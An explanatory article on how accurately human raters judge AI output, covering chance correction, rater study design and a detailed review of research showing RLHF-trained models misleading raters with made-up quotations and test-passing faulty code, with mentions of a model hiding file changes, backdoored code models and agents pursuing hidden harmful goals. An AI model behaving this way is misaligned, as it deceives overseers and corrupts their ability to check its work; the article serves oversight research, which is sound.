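# Which tasks leave human raters of AI output near chance accuracy, and what help raises it

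## Why people grade AI output and how their accuracy is tested

Companies that build AI systems rely on people, usually called raters, to judge what the systems produce. A rater reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and records a verdict, for example that it is correct, or that it is better than another answer to the same question. These verdicts help to train AI models, compare models, and catch mistakes before an output reaches its users. Researchers can measure raters' accuracy by giving them outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. Raters do well on some tasks but little better than random guessing on others.

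### Where human verdicts enter

Human ratings of AI output have their widest effect when developers use them to train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call it the most popular method for the later stage of training, after a language model has learned from large amounts of text. Developers collect human ratings of a set of outputs, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating a person would give. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. They use the reward model in place of human raters because asking people about every output would cost too much.

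The developers want to know whether the output is correct, but a reward model only predicts how a person, who was probably in a hurry, would judge it. Earlier studies cited by Wen and colleagues found that people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long, or in agreement with what the rater already thought, and a reward model that imitates those people will reward the same traits.

A little arithmetic makes the consequence plain. Suppose a model answers correctly a share *c* of the time, raters approve a share *a* of its correct answers, and they also approve a share *f* of its wrong ones (*f* is the false approval rate). The share of all answers that win approval is then

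*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*.

With *c* at 0.5, *a* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.4, approval is 60%. Training can raise it to 70% by making the model right three times in four. It can also reach 70%, and earn the same reward, without making the model right more often, if the wrong answers become convincing enough to raise *f* to 0.6. Wen and colleagues observed something close to the second outcome in their experiments.

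Human verdicts also determine which model is rated best. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a request, see the outputs of two models and say which they prefer. Companies use the resulting ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their products, although many of the people who give such ratings are anonymous and untrained, and spend only about a minute on the task. A model's rating can rise because it has become more persuasive, even if it is no more accurate. Developers who spot-check a few examples may not notice, since they are human raters too.

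In deployed systems, a human reviewer's verdict is often the last check on AI output. For example, a programmer reads an AI-written change before it goes into a product, or an editor compares an AI-written summary with its source. A single mistaken approval lets an error through, however accurate the reviewer is on average.

The problem is more pressing now because the systems under review are improving fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, report that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Progress is weaker where success is hard to check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting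 by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human judgment matters most on these tasks, where a computer can't simply run tests to check the work.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to help people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to provide reliable supervision (labels, rewards or criticism) that remains effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Researchers often describe the problem as a weak judge with good intentions evaluating a stronger system whose intentions are uncertain. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness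 in judges that has little to do with skill: people who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it, including when it is wrong.

### How researchers build a rater study

A rater study uses a set of items, each pairing an output with a gold label, the answer that researchers treat as true when they score a rater's verdict. In a fairly typical example, Wen and colleagues tested raters on code and reading. For code, they used APPS, a public collection of programming problems, and counted a program as correct if it passed every test that came with its problem. People had written these tests, an average of 34 per problem, without time pressure. For reading, they used questions from the QuALITY dataset, described below. They drew 250 questions at random from each collection and had raters judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. Raters did not know which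 version had produced an answer, and no rater saw the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task through the freelancing website Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the code, they recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Recchia and colleagues wanted raters without relevant expertise, so they gave 106 British freelancers questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Each participant got 48 questions with two possible answers, spread over several weeks. The researchers used simulation to choose the number of participants, which gave them a 90% chance of detecting a form of help that raised scores by about four questions in 48. The study could easily miss a smaller benefit. The ten programmers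 in the other study are even weaker evidence about programmers in general, although comparing each rater's error rate on the two models removes some of the noise.

Raters' accuracy depends heavily on how much time they have and which tools they can use. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Their readers used the full three minutes, which suggests that the limit lowered their accuracy. The programmers could write their own test cases and run the code, and the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study could look things up online. A score from such a study applies to raters with the same time limit and tools, and it may be a poor guide to how accurate someone with several hours would be.

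Most designs also give raters an incentive to be accurate. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. On code, the payment also depended on stated confidence. A verdict given with certainty earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, a verdict given at 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if incorrect, and declaring oneself unsure earned $2. A programmer with no idea whether the code works would therefore earn the most by claiming certainty, averaging $5, compared with $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for admitting ignorance. The researchers wanted to discourage people from staying undecided, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities. Bowman and colleagues paid their participants by the hour with no bonus for accuracy, and judged from the participants' extensive notes that all of them had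 made a serious effort.

Experiments also differ in how often the AI is wrong. In many, the researchers assign a model to argue for the correct answer half the time and for an incorrect answer the other half. A rater who always believes the model then scores 50%, and the study includes as many wrong answers as right ones. Recchia and colleagues instead let the model give the answer it would normally give. This is closer to ordinary use, where people know that a system is right most of the time, and it tempts raters more to trust the model. It also makes a high score harder to interpret, because a rater who blindly trusts a good model will score well too.

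### Scoring tasks that have no known answer

All of this depends on having gold labels, but *scalable oversight* matters for tasks on which people cannot tell good work from bad. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle by definition to evaluate performance on such tasks, so they also struggle to verify that an oversight method has worked. Researchers can score a rater's verdict only if somebody already knows the answer, so the tasks they can test are not quite the ones they are worried about. In practice, when a system seems to misbehave, an overseer may likewise be unable to tell whether the system or their own understanding is at fault. Having another AI model do the grading helps only if that model is trustworthy, which also needs checking.

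Researchers test raters' accuracy by setting up tasks where the experimenter knows something the rater doesn't. They commonly plant errors, hide a text from the rater, or use "sandwiching", where the model's ability falls between that of lay people and experts.

The most direct way to test raters' accuracy is to plant errors. The researcher takes an output, usually one that seems sound, inserts a mistake and records where it is. Raters then either find the mistake or approve the output. This works for code, summaries and anything else a person can deliberately introduce an error into. However, the researcher can be sure only of the planted mistake. The output may contain others, and a rater who reports one of those can appear to be raising a false alarm.

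Planted mistakes may also differ from the ones that models make on their own. Wen and colleagues found such a difference with automatic detectors, which are programs that use the numbers inside a model as it processes text to estimate whether its output is faulty. One detector almost perfectly identified the flawed programs written by a model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the request. It scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A similar detector did little better than guessing on programs from a model that had come to mislead people through ordinary RLHF. Detectors are software rather than human raters, so the parallel is loose, but the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that people who catch planted errors will also catch accidental ones.

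Another way to create the gap is to ask about a document that the AI (or a human adviser) can read and the judge cannot. The judge sees the arguments, and often some quotations from the document, and has to decide which answer is right. Gold labels are easy to get because anyone who reads the whole document can answer the question. The weakness is that the judge lacks access to the text rather than the ability to understand it. Help that works for someone who could have answered after half an hour's reading might do nothing for someone who would not follow the subject however long they read. A tight time limit is a milder version of the same method, since the rater has the text but not enough time to read it all.

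Sandwiching comes closer to a gap in ability between people and the model. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into an experimental programme and ran a first small trial. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical lay people but less capable than experts. The lay participants then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any method except help from experts, which includes anything experts have written on the subject. When the participants are satisfied, experts judge how well they did. Cotra's example is whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. They would have to judge reliability some other way, such as by accepting only answers that the model gives consistently and for consistent reasons.

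This design is appealing because experts catch the mistakes before they affect anyone. The long-term aim is a method that lay people could trust on the first attempt, without an expert checking the result. In practice, most studies use a simpler version in which existing gold labels replace the experts and participants can question the model but not retrain it. Bowman and colleagues made both simplifications and also told participants the right answer after each question, feedback that nobody overseeing a truly superior system would have.

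Sandwiching requires experts who are clearly better than the model at the task. Once the model matches them, a study has to rely on labels that a computer can check or find harder material. The design is still useful in subjects where experts lead, but there are probably fewer of these each year.

### The QuALITY reading dataset

Many of the later experiments use reading questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which was built to test whether language models could understand long documents. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. Most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens (units such as words and punctuation marks), or roughly 4,000 words. Bowman and colleagues estimate that each text ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

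Twenty-two freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, wrote the questions. Each read a whole text, wrote ten questions with four possible answers each, and earned bonuses for questions that were hard but fair. Three or five other people, depending on the part of the dataset, then read the text with no time limit and answered every question. The gold label is the majority vote of these readers and the writer. Pang and colleagues threw out any question that produced no clear majority, or that most readers considered ambiguous or unanswerable, and kept 88% of the original set.

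To check that skimming was not enough, five more people answered each question with only 40 seconds to read the text and five seconds to choose. Most of them got the answer wrong on half of the questions, which form the "hard" half of the dataset. Picking the option that shares the most vocabulary with the text gives 26.6% accuracy, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

The gold labels are good but not perfect. Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer a sample of 367 questions with no time limit, and the readers' majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time (97.0% on the easier questions and 89.1% on the hard ones). Some of the disagreement is presumably due to careless reading, and some may be due to mistakes in the labels, so even an excellent rater should not be expected to score 100%.

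Experimenters have adapted the dataset in ways that change how to interpret a score. Bowman and colleagues kept the four options and set a five-minute limit, which is too short to read the whole story. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, which raises the score for guessing from 25% to 50%. They gave their raters three minutes with the text and the model's argument. In the hidden-text experiments, the judge does not get the story.

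## What counts as near chance

A rater who answers half of the original QuALITY questions correctly has learned something from the text, but guessing would give the same accuracy on the two-option version that Wen and colleagues used. Researchers therefore have to correct for guessing before they compare accuracy figures from different studies.

### Correcting for guesses

The guess rate, *g*, is the accuracy that random guessing would give, such as 1/2 with two options and 1/4 with four. The chance-corrected score is

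(accuracy − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

The score is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect record, and negative for accuracy below guessing. The formula assumes that a rater knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest. That rater's accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*, and solving for *k* gives the formula. Someone who knows one item in five and guesses the other four would score 0.2. Real raters often have partial knowledge (a person who rules out two of four options and then guesses will be right half the time), so the score is only a rough guide to how much they know.

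Accuracy of 34% on four-option questions is as close to chance as 56% on two-option questions, although the raw figures are 22 points apart. Subtracting chance accuracy and dividing by the gap between chance and perfect accuracy gives (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12 for the first and (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.12 for the second.

If the number of options varies within a test, researchers can correct for guessing question by question. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests AI models on audiovisual art, and *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests them on industrial machines, both do this. With *k* now standing for the number of options, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1/(*k* − 1), so random guessing averages zero. On a four-option question, a wrong answer scores −1/3. When an answer has several parts, *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, multiplies the chances of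 guessing each part correctly. Guessing two yes/no fields and one choice from four succeeds 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 of the time, or once in 16.

These guess rates assume that the guesser has spotted no pattern in the answers. CulturalBench, a set of questions about different cultures, asks for four true-or-false judgments per question. A rater who must get all four right would succeed about 6% of the time by flipping coins. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that exactly one statement is true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions. Someone who noticed this and marked one statement true at random would score about 23%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and the correct answer was always Option 1. Anyone who noticed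 could have scored 100% without reading the questions, though the researchers doubt that this affected the results much.

From here on, "near chance" means a chance-corrected score below 0.2 on a task with a fixed set of options. That means accuracy under 60% with two options and under 40% with four, provided that raters can't gain by always giving the same verdict. The cut-off is a convention, and 0.15 or 0.25 would be just as easy to defend.

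Researchers disagree about whether scores need correcting for chance. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012), a paper about software that sorts items into categories, describes disputes over when to correct and how to model a guess. Some corrections use only how often each category is the correct answer, while others also use how often the classifier picks it. According to the paper, the simpler kind never changes the ranking of classifiers tested on the same data, because it adjusts all of them equally. It is therefore useful mainly for comparing results across tasks.

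### Approving right and wrong answers

When raters approve or reject single outputs, their accuracy depends on the three quantities from the earlier calculation: the share of outputs that are correct (*c*), the share of correct outputs that the rater approves (*a*) and the false approval rate (*f*). Accuracy can therefore be high simply because most of the outputs are correct.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct. A rater approves 90% of the correct answers (72 of 80) and 70% of the wrong ones (14 of 20), rejecting the other 6 wrong answers. The rater therefore judges 72 + 6 = 78 answers correctly.

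| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *f*) | 78% |
| Deference baseline | *c* | 80% |
| False approval rate | *f* | 70% |
| Detection rate | 1 − *f* | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | (*a* + 1 − *f*) / 2 | 60% |
| d-prime | *z*(*a*) − *z*(*f*) | 0.76 |

The deference baseline is the accuracy a rater would get by accepting every answer. Here it is 80%, which is higher than the rater's own accuracy. The review did reduce the share of wrong answers, from 20% of the original set to 16% of those the rater approved (14 of 86), but the rater also rejected eight correct answers.

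Balanced accuracy is the average of the rater's accuracy on correct outputs and on wrong ones. Someone who approves everything is right on all the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones, so their balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the mix. Correcting balanced accuracy for a guess rate of 50% gives *a* − *f*, which statisticians call informedness or Youden's J. *ADABOOK & MULTIBOOK* (2020), a machine-learning paper, notes that this is basically the formula for removing guesses from multiple-choice results. In the example it is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, exactly at the near-chance cut-off. Applying the same correction to the raw 78% would have given 0.56 and made the rater look quite capable. When a set has many more correct outputs than wrong ones, or the reverse, balanced accuracy, corrected this way, is the right figure to compare with the 0.2 cut-off.

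D-prime comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The theory assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how sound it is. Impressions of wrong outputs form a bell curve, and impressions of correct outputs form a second curve with the same width but a higher centre. The rater approves everything above some threshold. D-prime is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, so it is 0 for a rater who can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones. In the formula, *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. In the example, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.7) is 0.52, so d-prime is 0.76.

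If the same rater became stricter but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, they might approve 65% of the correct answers and 35% of the wrong ones. D-prime would still be about 0.76, but balanced accuracy would rise from 60% to 65%, and accuracy on these 100 answers would fall from 78% to 65%. For a rater with no lean towards approval or rejection, the near-chance line is a d-prime of about 0.5. D-prime assumes bell curves, and few studies publish enough detail to check that assumption.

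Papers use "false positive" for different mistakes. Wen and colleagues call the false approval rate the "human false positive rate", and compute it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates cover the same questions. In studies of bug-finding, a false positive is usually the opposite mistake, flagging a bug in code that works.

Raters can fail to pass the deference baseline even when they have time to research each question. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model was right on 75% of two-option questions. Lay raters who saw its answers and then spent about 20 minutes per question on web research averaged 73% to 74%. That is far above the 50% guess rate, but no better than believing the model every time.

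A rater can beat the baseline without being able to check the AI's work. Suppose a rater knows the answer to 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answer on the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time on both kinds of question, the rater scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%, better than the model alone, without evaluating any of its arguments. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy partly explains why participants succeeded in the earlier trial by Bowman and colleagues. The strategy stops working as models improve, because the rater knows better than the model on fewer questions.

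### Low scores that have other causes

A reviewer with a low detection rate may still be well above chance, depending on the false alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer flags 30% of the faulty passages in a document. If the same reviewer also flags 30% of the sound passages, the flags carry no information. If the reviewer flags only 2% of the sound passages, d-prime is about 1.5, well above the zero expected from guessing. A study that counts the errors people found but not their false alarms can show that many errors get through, which may matter more in practice, but it can't show that the reviewers were near chance.

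How often raters agree is also a poor measure of their accuracy. Two people who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on only 68% of items. People who fall for the same trick will agree perfectly and all be wrong. In the programming part of Wen and colleagues' study, raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with actual correctness. Some papers also apply the correction for guessing to agreement. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), for example, applies it to the agreement between a model's answers and its own later checks. The result looks like a chance-corrected accuracy but measures consistency.

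On free-text questions, where people write their own answer, guessing is right about 0% of the time. Someone who gets 10% of such questions right probably knows something about those 10%. The formula would give a score of 0.10, but calling that near chance would be misleading, so the convention covers only tasks with fixed options. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, mixes both formats, so its overall score has no single guess rate.

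The last confusion is between answering a question and checking someone else's answer. Xu and colleagues' participants picked the right option on 38.3% of the GPQA questions, a chance-corrected score of 0.18, which by the convention is near chance at answering. They were lay people with experience of evaluating AI, they could search the web, and the interface encouraged them to finish each question within ten minutes. They saw no AI answers in this part of the study, so the result doesn't measure how well they would have checked one.

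Checking a proposed answer is often easier than finding one. Few people can factor a large number, but anyone with a calculator can multiply two proposed factors. Checking can be harder, though, as when a rater who would have chosen correctly from the text alone reads a persuasive argument for the wrong option. Chance accuracy also differs, at 25% for guessing on a four-option question and 50% for blindly approving or rejecting one proposed answer when half the proposals are correct. With only two options, rejecting one answer means choosing the other, so the tasks differ only in whether the rater has seen the AI's argument for its answer.

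### Accuracy below chance and majority votes

Raters sometimes score below chance. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, after the model underwent one form of training, raters misjudged 58.5% of its answers to two-option reading questions, an accuracy of 41.5%. On 250 questions, bad luck alone would rarely produce a result that low. Raters who are consistently below chance are responding to something real in the material that misleads them, and reversing all their verdicts would put them above chance.

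Simpler explanations for a low score, such as a reluctance to accuse, need to be ruled out before concluding that raters were misled. Xu and colleagues showed people transcripts from SHADE-Arena, in which AI agents carry out office-style tasks and some also pursue a hidden harmful goal. Raters had to say whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious, and they were right 43.8% of the time. But 71 of the 106 transcripts were deceptive, so a rater who always answered "yes" would have scored 67%. A rater who ignored the transcripts and called a random 30% of them suspicious would have scored about 43%, so a reluctance to accuse could produce this figure by itself.

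The labels may also be flawed. Raters seemed to have been wrong to follow an AI's "suspicious" verdict on one SHADE-Arena transcript, but when Shi and colleagues reread it, they found that the agent had leaked data. The label seemed to record whether the sabotage had succeeded, not whether the behaviour was suspicious.

When studies combine verdicts by majority vote, the vote strengthens whatever tendency the raters share, so it matters a great deal whether their accuracy is above or below 50%. Suppose each rater is right 55% of the time on every item and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right 57.5% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84% of the time. If each rater is right 45% of the time instead, those figures fall to 42.5% and about 16%.

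Real panels gain less than this because people make many of the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. On SHADE-Arena, Xu and colleagues saw accuracy fall with voting from 43.8% to 42.2%, a difference of one transcript out of the 64 they scored.

Voting can lower accuracy even when raters average above 50%. If raters are 90% accurate on half of the items and 30% accurate on the other half, where the wrong answer is tempting, they average 60%. A large panel would get nearly all of the easier items right and nearly all of the tempting ones wrong, for an accuracy of about 50%. With more than two options, voting can help even when raters are individually below 50%, because the right answer only needs more votes than each other option. On GPQA, voting raised accuracy from 38.3% to 44.3%.

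Since panel size affects accuracy, comparisons are fair only between panels of the same size. On one set of factual questions in Shi and colleagues' study, leftover data from an earlier collection gave the unassisted group about seven verdicts per question, while the groups with AI help had about three. The larger panels made unassisted raters seem more accurate and reversed the apparent effect of the help, until the researchers removed the old data.

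### How many judgments a study needs

Small studies can't tell a weak ability from none. Suppose raters' true accuracy is *p* and researchers want to show that it differs from 50%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number of independent judgments they need is roughly

[1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)².

Reliably distinguishing raters' accuracy from chance takes about 4,900 independent judgments if their true accuracy is 52%, about 780 if it is 55%, and about 190 if it is 60%. A study with 100 independent judgments and a result of 57% has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67%. That range includes both pure guessing and accuracy well above the near-chance line, so failing to show that raters do better than chance is weak evidence that they can't.

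The calculation assumes independent judgments, but most studies collect several verdicts on each item, and a misleading question will probably mislead everyone who sees it. With *m* verdicts per item and a correlation *r* between verdicts on the same item, *n* verdicts are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. Ten raters who each judge the same 78 items produce 780 verdicts, but with a correlation of 0.3 these are worth only about 210 independent ones.

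The loss of precision can be larger still when the same few people supply all the verdicts. Shi and colleagues had raters judge whether an AI assistant's final message was deceptive, with three verdicts on each of 371 test items. Accuracy was 45.8%. If the 1,113 verdicts had been independent, the 95% interval would have run from about 43% to 49%, low enough to conclude that raters were below 50%. After allowing for repeated items and raters, the researchers reported an interval of 39% to 53%, about as precise as 200 independent judgments would give. Only 31 people had rated these items without help, so a few unusually good or bad raters could shift the result.

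Recchia and colleagues used a statistical model with a separate adjustment for each participant and each question. On the model's scale, questions varied about three times as much as participants did. The participants gave around 5,000 final verdicts, but all on the same 48 questions, and the AI was wrong on just 12 of those. Any estimate of how readily these raters accept wrong answers depends on those 12 questions, and recruiting more raters would have done little to improve it.

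## How training on human approval makes errors harder to see

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model to win approval makes its mistakes harder for people to catch. In their reading experiment, raters scored 57.1% on answers from the model before RLHF and 41.5% on its answers afterward. The researchers call this effect "U-sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because they never told the model to mislead anyone.

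### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Each output in this experiment has three separate scores: whether it is correct, whether a hurried rater approves of it, and the automatic reward used in training, which approximates that approval. RLHF raises the automatic reward directly, and approval can rise with it even when correctness does not. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a paper on raters who see only part of what a model does, describes a model that gives the answer a user wants and then alters a file out of sight so that the answer appears true. The model earns a high reward, so training makes this behaviour more common.

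Wen and colleagues ran three versions of the training. For the two reading versions, they trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, to pick one of two answers and argue for it. One version used a "task-specific" reward model, trained to predict people's verdicts on 8,525 arguments about QuALITY questions. The other used a "general" reward model, trained on 38,716 choices between pairs of outputs on Chatbot Arena.

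For programs, the researchers started with another 7-billion-parameter model, Deepseek-Coder, but had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Student raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests, those the model's attempts passed most often before training. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. However, it also trained the model directly to get past the kind of quick check the students used.

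To screen the readers, the researchers gave each of 45 hires ten practice items and kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy and especially those who agreed with the model blindly. They kept ten of 20 programmers, dropping people who were careless or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's work. The remaining raters judged outputs for 250 questions per task, with the time limits and pay scheme described earlier.

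### Rater accuracy before and after training

Wen and colleagues report error rates, which the table converts to accuracy and to chance-corrected scores with a guess rate of 50%.

| Task and reward | Accuracy before → after | Chance-corrected score | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 57.1% → 41.5% | 0.14 → −0.17 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 59.2% → 51.8% | 0.18 → 0.04 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
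| Programs, two easiest tests | 68.7% → 54.3% | 0.37 → 0.09 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On the reading task, the raters were near chance even before the training. They had too little time to read the whole text, so they must often have relied on the model's argument, and the model was right only about half the time. Their accuracy was almost exactly at chance after training with the general reward model, and below chance after training with the task-specific one. When half the answers are correct, accuracy below 50% means raters approve wrong answers more often than right ones.

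Programming is the only task on which raters started clearly above chance and fell to near it. Raw accuracy alone can't establish this, because only about 35% of the untrained model's programs were correct, so a rater who rejected every program would have scored about 65%. If the share of correct programs stayed about the same, the error and false approval rates together imply that balanced accuracy, which weights correct and incorrect programs equally, still fell from roughly 68% before training to 55% after. Corrected for guessing, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fall is from about 0.36 to 0.10.

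Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 on programs. Correctness barely changed, falling by 1.8 points with the general reward model.

The decline affected most raters. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, for 76% with the general one, and for nine of the ten programmers. The evidence is weakest for programs, where the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Raters kept up their effort. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

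The overall error rates are probably less precise than 250 questions would suggest, because some questions count more than others in the totals. Wen and colleagues chose 100 questions that the model got right both before and after training, 100 that it got wrong both times, and 50 on which the result changed. They then weighted the answers to match the full set. This design still allows a fair comparison between wrong answers from before and after training.

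### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Wen and colleagues used raters' written explanations of their verdicts to work out what had fooled them. On reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training. The early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, while the later ones looked like real support. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases, the model quoted sentences from the story that seemed to support the wrong answer, which is harder to catch because the quotations are real.

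After training, the model also argued for the same answer throughout. Before, it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. Its mistakes about cause and effect also became subtler, whereas the earlier ones had been obvious enough for raters to point out.

The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test a rater wrote, usually three to five, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first. One of the trained model's programs passed four of a rater's tests and completely convinced the rater that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests. In another case, the rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full tests, but recognized that the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3%, was faulty.

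The code had also become harder to read. Faulty programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, which the model was good at passing. Many raters also began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual input, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines, so this quick check stopped working.

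Training on human approval also affected raters' confidence, although the pay scheme makes the confidence figures only a rough guide. On the reading task, raters more often marked wrong answers as correct with complete certainty after the training. On the programming task, the increase was mainly in wrong programs marked as correct with 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know how easy it is to miss a bug.

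### Rewarding correctness instead

If flawed rewards cause the problem, a perfect reward should reduce it. Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. People then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than under the imitation rewards. On programs, raters' confidence also matched their accuracy better.

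The reading result is less encouraging than it looks because the scoring counts "unsure" as a rejection. Training didn't reward the model for improving its explanations, so raters found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure". This kept the false approval rate down without showing that raters could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Rewarding correctness can also make output harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding them only for right answers. The solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right from wrong before this training, but became slower and less accurate as it went on.

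Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model as a checker and rewarded solutions that were both correct and convincing to it. They also trained the same large model to write convincing wrong solutions, and used these to make the checker harder to fool. After training, people judged the solutions written to be correct about as accurately as they had judged the original model's, and the model solved far more problems than before. It still solved fewer than a version trained only on correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax". The method needs problems with known answers, so it doesn't directly help when nobody can supply them.

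### Was the model able to be right?

The most serious criticism of the reading experiment is that the model could rarely have worked out the correct answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut each story to under 500 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. When they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check the shortened stories, it rated 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models were given none of the story. An appendix to the original paper lists the training inputs and does not include a story, but Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never presents the missing text as part of the design.

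A model in this position can learn to sound right but not to be right more often. The missing text would also explain much of the invented evidence, since the model had little real evidence to quote. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the reward rose and correctness fell slightly, as in the original. They also noticed that their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

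They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so training now taught the model to answer correctly. They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness, but another of their runs counts against this. When they used the new model and prompts with the story cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern still disappeared. The missing text clearly stopped the model from learning the task, but it is less clear whether it also made the model misleading.

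*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, so they cut them. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That describes some human rating, but it is hard to reconcile with the original paper's claim to have studied a standard training process, because a company that wanted a model to answer questions about documents would presumably let the model read them.

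The raters could read the full story, and they got worse at judging the answers. The critique doesn't change that result, but it weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three versions and used no human raters, so nobody knows how well people would judge the corrected model. It might be right 72% of the time and still be very convincing when it is wrong. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

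The programming result is better supported. The experiment cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. A larger reservation is that the reward imitated the students' own simple tests, and one based on more thorough testing might not have produced the same tricks.

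### Evidence from newer models

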